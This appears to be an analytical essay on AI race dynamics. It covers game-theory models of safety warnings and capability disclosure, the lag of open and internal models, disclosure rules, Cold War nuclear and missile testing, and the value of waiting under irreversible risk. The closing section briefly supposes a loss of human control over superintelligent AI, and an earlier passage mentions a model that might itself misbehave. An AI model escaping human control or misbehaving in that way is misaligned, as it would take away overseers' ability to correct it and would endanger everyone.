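If X tells Y that a new model is dangerous and that both should slow down, Y may suspect that X just wants Y to slow down. Suppose Y thinks X would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise Y's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 60%. If Y could check the evidence well enough that X would risk a false alarm only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 18 and Y's estimate would rise to 95%.

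*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A laboratory that shows only its most alarming evidence can make the other trust all of it less. Warnings are most credible when the recipient can almost verify them itself. A developer far ahead of everyone else may be the only one able to see a new danger, but it is therefore in the worst position to convince others of it.

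Even a convincing warning may not lead laboratories to act together. In the model, they fail to do so because they are afraid of losing their place in the race and set too high a threshold for the risk at which they would act.

### Whether rivals should know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that an AI race is often no safer when every team knows how strong the others are. In the paper's model, each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone.

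A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
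| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is safest when the teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers find out how hard it is by training larger AI systems. So the learning that is supposed to justify a race makes it more dangerous in the model, even if no team reveals anything to its rivals.

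Whether it is better for teams to keep their capabilities secret or publish them depends on the circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this by letting luck play a part. Two states each choose a safety level, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

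1 / (1 + e<sup>−md</sup>)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 30.

When capabilities are public, how careful the states are depends on the gap between their capabilities. If the gap is wide, the laggard has little reason to abandon its precautions because it still couldn't catch up, and the leader can be careful and still win. Both states take fewer precautions when the gap is narrow, since either could win by doing so. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins. A leader whose capability is 0.9 above its rival's takes no risk, while one 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance that its technology will cause a disaster.

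When capabilities are private, each state knows only its own. A strong state stays fairly careful even if its rival happens to be close behind, but a weak one cuts corners even when it is too far behind to win, because it doesn't know how large the gap is.

Publishing capabilities therefore helps when rivals are far apart and does harm when they are close. The harm is slight if small leads don't decide the race, because cutting corners then barely improves a state's chances. But if small leads do decide it, close races can become so dangerous that secrecy is safer overall. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, publishing lowers the risk when m is below 6 and raises it above 6.

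Nobody has measured m for AI, but it probably rises as the technology becomes better understood. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American, Soviet and German scientists published major results on nuclear fission while a bomb seemed remote, and that the Americans began hiding theirs around 1940, when success looked closer. An accelerating takeoff would also raise m, because a lead of a few weeks could grow into a decisive one. Publishing test results may therefore be safer early in an AI race than near its end.

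In both models, rivals choose their safety levels once and can't negotiate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model an agreement under which the winner gives part of any enormous profit to good causes. In this version, firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead rarely want to withdraw once they learn everyone's capabilities. So an agreement can survive the firms learning who is ahead, at least if they made it early.

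### What a rival reveals by quitting

A developer can lie about its results, but it is less likely to abandon a promising project just to mislead a rival. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies two firms racing for an invention that may not be feasible. Each starts with private evidence about the invention's promise. After that, a firm sees only whether anyone has succeeded and whether its rival is still in the race. Both firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without success.

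Suppose the invention has a 50% chance of being feasible. Each firm runs a preliminary test that gives an encouraging result 70% of the time if the invention is feasible and 30% of the time if it isn't. X gets an encouraging result, which raises its estimate to 70%. If Y's result were encouraging too, the estimate would be 84%, so X has some reason for hope as long as Y keeps going. Then Y quits, and X works out that Y's result must have been discouraging. The two results cancel out, and X's estimate drops back to 50%. If X needed 60% to justify the expense, it will quit too and regret not quitting sooner.

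Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. It can make firms quit at almost the same time even when their costs and prospects are quite different. They suggest the massively parallel "fifth generation" computers of the 1980s as an example. Programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe had all abandoned the idea by the early 1990s.

If a leading AI company suddenly cancelled its largest data centres, its rivals could learn a lot about the returns to scale. While it kept spending, they would know that its results weren't terrible, but not whether they were adequate or extraordinary, so they couldn't tell whether the returns were steep.

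### How large the lead is and how long it lasts

Companies have used models internally before release for years, but outsiders could seldom tell how far ahead those models were. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a machine-written summary of the report, none of those models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. Some of the documented models may still have been unavailable to customers, but rivals knew roughly what they could do.

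The gap may have grown since then. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people described debates inside the companies, including one about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anonymous employees' accounts are weaker evidence than an evaluator's tests, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was public, and an unreleased version of Claude produced it.

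The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to keep growing. Releasing a model takes legal work, safeguards and extra training that slow down a company's research, while the profit from selling today's model looks small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first. Faster progress also widens the gap that each month of delay creates. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead can do tasks about three times as long. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, it could do tasks ten times as long.

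This delay also makes it harder for rivals to hold back. In an extension of its main model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supposes that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. If two firms have agreed to pause and one secretly resumes, the other can't respond until it finds out. The longer that takes, the larger the cheater's lead and the greater the temptation to cheat.

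Once a developer releases a model, rivals can test what it can do, but they still have to work out how to build one. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. *How far behind are open models* compares them with the best closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The closed models in the comparison were ones outsiders could test, so open models would be further behind whatever the leading companies were using internally.

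That lag includes both independent discovery and copying, which can happen in several ways:

- **Publication.** A research paper explains a method to everyone, but a company can simply stop publishing. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, which found that firms typically relied on secrecy and lead time to protect the profits from their inventions.
- **Staff.** People who change employers take with them a knowledge of what worked and what failed. Rumours travel even faster, though they can be wrong, as OpenAI found when it raced to match a Navier–Stokes solution that its rivals didn't have.
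- **Imitation.** A developer can train a model on the answers of a better one. This requires access to the better model, so a company that keeps it internal makes imitation much harder.
- **Spying.** A thief who obtains a model's parameters gets the whole model, including one that its owner never released. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a world where spying makes secrets impossible as one where capabilities are public. But if the leader doesn't know about a theft, it will still expect its rival to be ignorant.

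Rivals could learn some of a nuclear test's secrets from its fallout, but a training run leaves nothing comparable to collect, and satellites show only the data centre.

### What developers have to disclose

American rules in late 2026 mostly concern how companies manage risk, and knowing how a company tests its models helps a rival much less than knowing the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists transparency bills that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois.

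California's SB 53 goes further on internal models. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so rivals don't see them.

Ding's example provides a good argument for that confidentiality. When the example adds a confidential way to report dangers, the chance that a competitor speeds up after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and both advanced and less advanced laboratories report more of what they find. But a confidential report doesn't bring two rivals' expectations closer together. California could learn that X's latest model was alarmingly capable while Y still believed that returns were shallow.

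At the national level there are only voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and the government is considering whether to make it legally binding.

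In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could confirm what a company says about its internal models, which would make exaggeration harder. But rivals will learn something only if the auditor can see those models and is allowed to publish its findings. All the signatories are American, so the accord doesn't require Chinese developers to reveal anything in return.

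METR's pilot shows how much a company can withhold even from a cooperative evaluator. The four companies couldn't veto the final report, but they could redact or anonymise anything about themselves that wasn't already public. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left without METR telling anyone, whereas in Moscarini and Squintani's model, exit is the one signal a firm can't conceal.

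Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the opposite extreme, in which every laboratory publishes all its capability findings at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the paper's illustrative model, three racing laboratories complete the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. The result depends on every laboratory publishing everything immediately, which none has a reason to do alone.

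Patel's proposal is less demanding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the company to make the model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it this way. Rivals could then test each model before its owner gained much from it. He argues that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor.

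That is persuasive if the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, but less so if the danger is misuse. A model that could help build a biological weapon is riskier when millions of strangers can use it than when only a few hundred researchers can. The rule would also let competitors imitate the model's answers and, if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, could make a close and decisive race more dangerous by showing the rivals how close they are.

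## Nuclear and missile questions that only tests settled

Like AI developers, American and Soviet scientists in the 1940s and 1950s repeatedly had to decide which questions they could answer by calculation and which needed a full-scale test. Their record includes one calculation that was right, one that was badly wrong, and several tests whose results both sides could see. An AI developer can keep the results of a training run to itself, but a country can't hide a large nuclear explosion in the open air, because foreign instruments detect the blast and aircraft collect the fallout.

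### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In early 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller was thinking about a hydrogen bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that his first rough equations suggested it might set off the light elements in the earth's crust. The nitrogen in the air was another worry. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, called such a fire "the ultimate catastrophe", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. By the time the physicists met in Berkeley that summer, better calculations had made this look impossible. They exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945.

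Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report, after Trinity. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air produces energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and react, and loses it mainly when hot electrons radiate it away. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed that nearly every close collision at high energy would cause a reaction. Even with that assumption, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at about a hundred billion degrees, where losses were still 1.6 times gains. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature, and in so large a volume another kind of energy loss would have put the fire out.

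The report called its argument complicated, said it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and described more work as highly desirable. It also left open a remote chance that the air could burn in some less simple way.

The physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure, so a safety factor of 1.6 is much more reassuring than the same figure from a best guess, which would be alarming. Calculation could replace an experiment here because the most important unknown had a worst possible value, and the answer was the same even at that value. Nobody has a comparable worst case for what a much larger AI model could do.

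### Whether anyone could build a hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light ones. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel. In 1949 the American design, known as the Super, was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with an atomic bomb to ignite it. Nobody knew whether the deuterium would ignite or, if it did, keep burning.

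The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, and Teller and others soon demanded a crash programme to build the Super. In October the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against it. Most of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

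Fermi and Rabi's idea never reached President Truman as a serious option. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. On 31 January 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said there was no choice.

Within months, calculations showed that the Super, the main design for the hydrogen bomb, was unlikely to work. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant worked out that igniting the deuterium would take enormous amounts of tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form of hydrogen. A reactor that makes a kilogram of tritium could use the same neutrons to make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Fermi and Ulam then found that the reaction would probably die out even if it could be started.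 In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) quote the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who both thought that important parts of this work could have been done before Truman committed the country to building the weapon.

But the calculations applied only to that design. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller thought of using an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, not just heat it. Radiation from the first explosion would squeeze a separate package of deuterium so tightly that the fusion reaction could sustain itself. The new design was nearly the opposite of the old one. Bethe called it the product of several accidents and said that the 1950 results would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Teller thought it followed naturally from earlier work. Both men had a motive for their accounts, since Teller was accusing the laboratory of dawdling and Bethe was defending it.

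How much the pledge would have achieved depends on who was right. Two countries doing only modest theoretical work might have missed the idea for many years if it was a lucky accident, but both would soon have had a promising design on paper if it was a natural next step.

Some tests provide little new information. In the George test of May 1951, a huge atomic bomb ignited a small amount of deuterium and tritium, as almost everyone had expected. One physicist compared it to lighting a match with a blast furnace. The result was about equally likely whether or not a full hydrogen bomb would work, but the way George's designers had channelled radiation helped Teller develop the new idea for one.

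### The attempt to stop the first test

In the spring of 1952 the State Department set up a panel on disarmament, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. The government planned to test the new hydrogen bomb design that autumn. At a meeting on 6 May, another member, the engineer Vannevar Bush, suggested telling the Soviet Union that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. The United States could then find out, without inspections, whether the Soviet Union kept its word. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush offered this only as an illustration. John Ferguson, an official, objected that it would undercut the American position that disarmament had to begin with disclosure and inspection. Allen Dulles of the CIA suggested that the two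 countries attend each other's next atomic tests. They did attend each other's tests in 1988.

The panel came to take Bush's idea seriously. In its memorandum on the timing of the test (document 49 in the State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*), it argued that neither country could develop the weapon without testing it, that America would be safer if nobody did, and that the first explosion might end the chance of an agreement.

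It found no support in Washington. The State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) shows that in September officials thought no major new approach to disarmament was feasible before the end of the year, and that the United States already held a favourable position. The panel's members weren't even sure they should submit a report, because they feared a journalist would get hold of it, according to a record in the Truman Library (1952).

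Others wanted a shorter delay because the test would fall three days before a presidential election. Bethe wrote to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that politicians might use a success to persuade voters that America was now invincible. The letter appears in Wellerstein (2012), *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*. Truman would have preferred to wait until after the vote, but the commission's advisers said even a brief postponement would be too wasteful.

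The test, called Mike, took place on 1 November 1952 and settled the question that had been open in 1949. The device was the size of a house and yielded about 10 megatons, equal to 10 million tons of TNT and roughly twice what officials had expected.

### Whether a ban could have worked

Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, thought Truman made the right choice between the two options he was given, building the hydrogen bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. He regretted that nobody had offered Truman a third option, a ban on testing it.

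His argument rests on the difference between calculation and experiment. Under a test ban, both countries could have continued theoretical work, but the ban would have worked because neither could be sure its theory was right. Suppose Soviet designers give an untested bomb a 60% chance of working, but their generals will rely on it only if the chance is at least 95%. Reaching 95% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13. More calculations are unlikely to provide it because they might repeat the mistakes of the first ones. A test would provide it, but everyone would notice the test. Bush later called such an agreement "self-policing".

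The ban also had to come before the Mike test, when it would have treated the United States and the Soviet Union alike. Once the United States had a tested design, a ban on further tests would have left it with a weapon it could trust and the Soviet Union without one. Bundy concluded that for this proposal it was "then or never".

The first of three main objections is that Stalin would have refused or cheated. Soviet scientists had begun their own hydrogen bomb work, and Bundy found no sign that they or their government hesitated. Bundy claimed only that nobody asked Stalin, not that he would have accepted. Fermi and Rabi's proposal was less naive than the majority's on this point, because it didn't depend on Stalin following a good example. If he had refused, the United States could have gone ahead a few months later.

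American politics was a more immediate obstacle. China had just become communist, and Alger Hiss, an American official accused of spying for the Soviet Union, was convicted of perjury the same month Truman made his decision. Oppenheimer warned a colleague in 1949 that any plan less strict than America's existing proposal for international control would cause too much dissent to get through the government in time. Secrecy made this worse because Fermi and Rabi couldn't argue for their idea in public, and nobody in the government asked them to explain it.

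American officials raised the third objection in a paper in the National Security Archive, arguing that a moratorium would not preserve their lead. They said Soviet scientists could catch up on theory during the moratorium, and the Soviet government could then break the agreement and test what they had designed. Both sides can still learn from theory under a test ban, and the side that is behind has more left to learn that way.

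The effect of such cheating would have depended on how quickly the other side could respond. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the United States would have had plenty of time to catch up even if it had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test. The United States also had far more atomic bombs, and two weeks after Mike it tested a pure fission bomb with about forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Bundy found York persuasive on the technology but not on the politics, because he thought any president who had held back while the Soviet Union succeeded would have suffered terrible political damage.

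A later episode partly supports both sides. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without any inspections, and the pause lasted almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had obviously been preparing, and the United States resumed within about two weeks. Everyone saw the breach at once, as Bush would have predicted, but planning it had given the Soviet Union a head start. By then all three countries had hydrogen bombs, so the stakes were much lower than in 1952.

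A similar ban on very large AI training runs would be harder to police. The developer would also have a usable system as soon as training ended, whereas the Mike device was far too large to drop from an aircraft.

### A confident calculation that failed

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a smaller hydrogen device in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its solid fuel, lithium deuteride, needed no cooling and made the weapon easy to carry. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the highest predicted yield as 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

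The error came from the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected most of the useful reactions to come from lithium-6, but most of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, and it reacted much more than they had expected. The historian Lorna Arnold wrote that they had ignored this reaction. They were already planning to test lithium-7 separately, so Wellerstein thinks they knew about the reaction but weren't sure how well lithium-7 would burn.

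Bravo's designers were wrong by a factor of 2.5, which exceeds the ignition report's safety margin of 1.6. The two groups had similar training and worked only a few years apart. But the ignition report examined whether disaster was possible under the most dangerous assumptions, while the Bravo forecast depended on an estimate of how the fuel would behave. A forecast that depends on such an estimate needs a much larger margin, especially when people live nearby.

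Los Alamos National Laboratory says that fallout from the test spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached Marshall Islanders more than a hundred miles away, American servicemen, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The unexpected yield was partly responsible, but so were the device's design and location. About two-thirds of the energy came from fission, which produces most of the radioactive debris, and the device exploded at the surface of a coral reef. The blast broke the coral into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly, while they were still very radioactive.

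The Atomic Energy Commission could have learned about this danger from Mike, which had also exploded on a coral reef and produced a lot of fallout. But the wind carried Mike's fallout over open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands, so many planners concluded that there had been very little.

### Whether Mike gave away its own secret

A country that collects fallout from a rival's test can learn both that the bomb worked and how it was built. In a compressed fuel, neutrons are packed so densely that heavy atoms absorb many of them before decaying. This produces unusual isotopes and even new elements. Scientists discovered two, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have inferred from such debris that the fuel was compressed, which was the key to the design.

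They collected several pieces of evidence that Soviet scientists did this:

- American scientists had learned a great deal about the first Soviet atomic bomb from its fallout. In 1953 they used the same method to tell that a new Soviet device was not a true hydrogen bomb.
- British scientists told Bethe that they had found the compression idea by studying debris from the Soviet test of November 1955, which the Americans had given them.
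- The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb three years after Mike, about as long as Bethe would have expected it to need after studying the debris.
- Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, took a special interest in American fallout.

This shows only that the Soviet Union had an opportunity. Bethe admitted that he couldn't prove the Soviets had used it, and Hirsch and Mathews agreed that nobody knew. The three-year interval is weak evidence that they did, because it would be about as likely if Soviet scientists had found the idea themselves a year or so after Mike.

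Soviet designers later said that this is what happened. They dated their own version of the idea to early 1954 and said their methods of collecting fallout in 1952 were too poor to reveal anything. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow after Mike to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The designers had a reason to deny copying, but a ruined sample would be an odd story to invent, and it explains how they could have tried to learn from the fallout and failed.

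Soviet designers probably didn't learn about compression from Mike's debris, though the American government couldn't have known that beforehand. The designers could tell from the explosion alone that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and a rival's success can be encouraging even when it reveals no method. In 1950, the same information might have kept either country from giving up too soon.

Truman's officials worried greatly about what the spy Klaus Fuchs had told Moscow before he left Los Alamos in 1946. Hirsch and Mathews point out that Fuchs knew only the old design, which didn't work, so the Soviet Union would have wasted its effort if it had followed his information. Their point doesn't depend on what the Soviet Union learned from Mike.

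### Three kinds of missile question

In 1945 Vannevar Bush told the US Senate that a 3,000-mile rocket able to hit a city would be impossible for many years. Flight tests settled the matter in August 1957, when a Soviet R-7 missile flew about 6,000 kilometres from Kazakhstan to the Pacific coast. Earlier attempts that summer had failed, and the August flight revealed a new problem when the dummy warhead broke up on re-entering the atmosphere. Two months later, the launch of Sputnik on the same kind of rocket dispelled doubts about its range.

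Flight tests could show that a Soviet missile worked, but not how many the Soviet Union had. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap". Soviet leaders already knew the actual number, so the Americans needed only a way to observe the missiles. Their first successful spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

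The photographs resolved the disagreement about numbers, but they didn't immediately calm the rivalry. When American officials announced that the United States was far ahead, Nikita Khrushchev could no longer benefit from his boasts about Soviet missiles. A year later he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference. In the longer run, satellites made agreements easier. The 1972 treaties limiting missiles and missile defences relied on each country's own satellites to check the other's compliance.

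No number of tests could settle some questions, such as how accurate a country's missiles would be in a war. A country that wanted to destroy its enemy's missiles in their silos had to know this. American test missiles flew from California to the central Pacific, and Soviet ones flew east across Siberia. In a war both would have crossed the Arctic, where small differences in gravity could push them off course in ways that the test flights wouldn't reveal.

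Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 200 metres, and half of all test shots land within 100 metres. If the shots scatter evenly around the target, about 94% will destroy it, so an attack with one warhead for each of 1,000 silos would leave about 60 intact. If some feature of the wartime route also shifted every shot 200 metres to one side, only 41% would succeed, and almost 590 silos would survive. More tests over the Pacific would measure the scatter better but would not reveal the shift. They also could not show what would happen when crews fired hundreds of missiles at once with no time to prepare. In 1974 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that nobody could know how accurate the missiles would be in a real war.

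Missile defence has the same problem, and it also involves an enemy. An interceptor can hit a target in a test when its operators know roughly when and where the target will come. American interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles hit their targets in a little over half of about twenty tests between 1999 and 2023. But an attacker can study the defender's tests before choosing how many warheads to launch, what type of decoy to use and when to strike. How well the defence would work is therefore partly a choice question.

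This ignorance may have made war less likely, because a government that can't be sure of destroying its enemy's missiles has a strong reason not to try. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missile defences to two sites each and to ban the development and testing of sea-based, air-based and space-based systems, although neither knew how effective those might become. They could agree without settling the technical question because both saw that an unlimited contest between missiles and defences would be expensive and dangerous.

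### What the rivals did with the answers

The immediate effect of most nuclear tests was to speed up the arms race. The first Soviet atomic test led to Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and the success of Mike, the first American test of a full-scale hydrogen device, did little to reassure those who had pushed for it. Lewis Strauss, who soon took charge of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote afterwards that Mike didn't prove America had any lead. In August 1953 he warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had tested no atomic bombs for almost two years, which might mean it was moving straight to hydrogen bombs. Within a week the Soviet Union announced that it had exploded a hydrogen bomb. Strauss played down the test in public, but in private he thought it proved that America had to race.

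Strauss had treated both a success and a silence as reasons to go faster, and Galison and Bernstein think he would have been at least as alarmed if Mike had failed. Someone who draws the same conclusion from every result can't learn from tests, however clear. Rivals' expectations can't converge during a race if the people who interpret the evidence never revise their estimates.

Bravo came closest to producing an agreement, because of the harm it caused rather than what it revealed about yields. Protests followed around the world. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained of a future with "nothing but more and more bombs", and he and his secretary of state seriously considered asking the Soviet Union for a moratorium. The defence secretary, the military chiefs and Strauss opposed it, and in June Eisenhower reluctantly gave up the idea. But the pressure continued, and Los Alamos National Laboratory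 lists the outcry over Bravo as one cause of the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

That treaty moved the race underground instead of ending it. It also reduced what each side could learn about the other. Teller, who opposed the treaty, later regretted not telling the Senate that fallout had provided a lot of information about Soviet progress.

Both governments did learn from the tests how terrible a war would be, and this mattered for bargaining. By Fearon's reasoning, hydrogen bombs increased the harm both sides would suffer in a war so much that even a wide disagreement about who would win no longer ruled out peace. But the cost of continuing to build and test weapons rose far less. Both governments therefore had much more reason to avoid a war than to end the race, and for decades they avoided war while the race continued.

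## When a mistake cannot be undone

Bravo's fallout did lasting harm, but people could still learn from it, and nine years later governments banned such tests. An AI race might cause a disaster that leaves nobody able to act on the lesson. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names one danger that earlier arms races lacked, the loss of human control over AI far more intelligent than people. If each step of a race carries some risk of permanent disaster, we have to weigh that risk against whatever the race teaches.

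### The value of waiting

Economists worked out in the 1970s how the chance of a permanent loss should change a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. They showed that if a choice is permanent and information about it will arrive later, someone who goes by today's average expectation will build too soon, even if they don't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

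Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a powerful AI system this year and next. It gains 10 a year if the system is safe and loses 20 a year if it is harmful, and it puts the chance of harm at 30%. Allowing the system is worth 1 a year on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20), or 2 over both years. If the government waits a year and learns whether the system is safe, it will allow only a safe one, which is worth 7 on average (0.7 × 10). If it waits and learns nothing, it gets only the second year's 1. The difference of 6 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it exceeds the 1 that the government gives up by waiting.

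That calculation assumes learning by waiting, in which information arrives with time whatever the government does. With learning by doing, information arrives only if somebody builds or uses the system. The best choice then changes completely:

| Can the government withdraw the system? | What reveals the harm? | Value of allowing it now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Time | 2 | 7 |
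| No | Only use | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | Time | 8 | 7 |
| Yes | Only use | 8 | 1 |

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) analyses learning by doing. If the government can withdraw the system, it should accept a loss in the first year in exchange for what it learns. In one example, it should then allow the system as long as the chance of harm is below 50%, compared with 33% if it could learn nothing.

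If the government can't withdraw the system, a partial start may be best. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm in the first year equals the share of possible uses that the government allows. With the numbers above, the government should allow 58% of uses at first, which is worth 3.0, and allow the rest if no harm appears. Companies face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying at once, waiting, and running a pilot, which costs little and lets the firm learn things it wouldn't learn by waiting. But a partial start helps only when the danger comes from using the system. If the danger comes from finishing a training run, there may be no safe way to do only part of it.

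### How fast to go

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that people learn only by waiting. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. The longer the world goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that there won't be one. The best policy is to start in a few sectors and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

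Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should usually spread more slowly. It does more damage if people misuse it, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Private firms will adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger emerges at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology, mostly to keep the model simple. That assumption may suit harms that researchers can study in a laboratory, but it doesn't suit takeoff speed, because however long people wait, they won't see what happens when AI does all AI research unless someone lets AI do it.

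Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both time and scale. Some side effects may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. The firm in their model may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does from success or suffer less from failure. They show that the regulator can best protect itself against the worst case with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and is revised as evidence arrives. The firm can still go slower, and society gains too if it does, because even a firm with a greater appetite for risk has seen a reason to hold back.

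Koh and Sanguanmoo's firm has no rival, but Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a race can make waiting worthless. Suppose X and Y are rivals, launching first is worth 100, and a launch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. If Y is going to launch anyway, X expects to lose 200 by waiting but only 100 by launching first. X loses the same amount whoever causes the catastrophe, so that risk doesn't affect its choice, and both sides launch even though both would be better off if neither did. Tan concludes that even a warning shot, meaning a disaster too small to be final, won't slow the rivals while the winner still takes everything.

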